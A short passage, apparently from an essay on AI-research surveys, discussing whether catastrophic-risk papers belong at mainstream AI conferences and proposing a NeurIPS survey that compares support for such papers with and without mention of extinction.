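None of these surveys included a question on whether catastrophic-risk papers belong at mainstream AI conferences. Field's question about whether technical researchers should be concerned comes close, but a person can want colleagues to be concerned and still prefer that they publish papers on the risk elsewhere.

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of respondents agreed that machine learning institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it. This finding does not show whether respondents thought papers entirely about the consequences of AI research belong in conference proceedings.

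Conference organisers could ask researchers directly. Bommasani has already proposed surveying the NeurIPS community, and such a survey could show respondents the abstracts of a theorem on shutdown, an experiment on reward hacking and the gradual disempowerment paper. It could ask whether each paper falls within the main track's scope, whether it belongs in the position track, and whether the field should do more work of that kind. A random half of the respondents could see versions that don't mention extinction. If they rated the same theorem or experiment more highly, organisers would know that mentioning extinction reduced support for the work.
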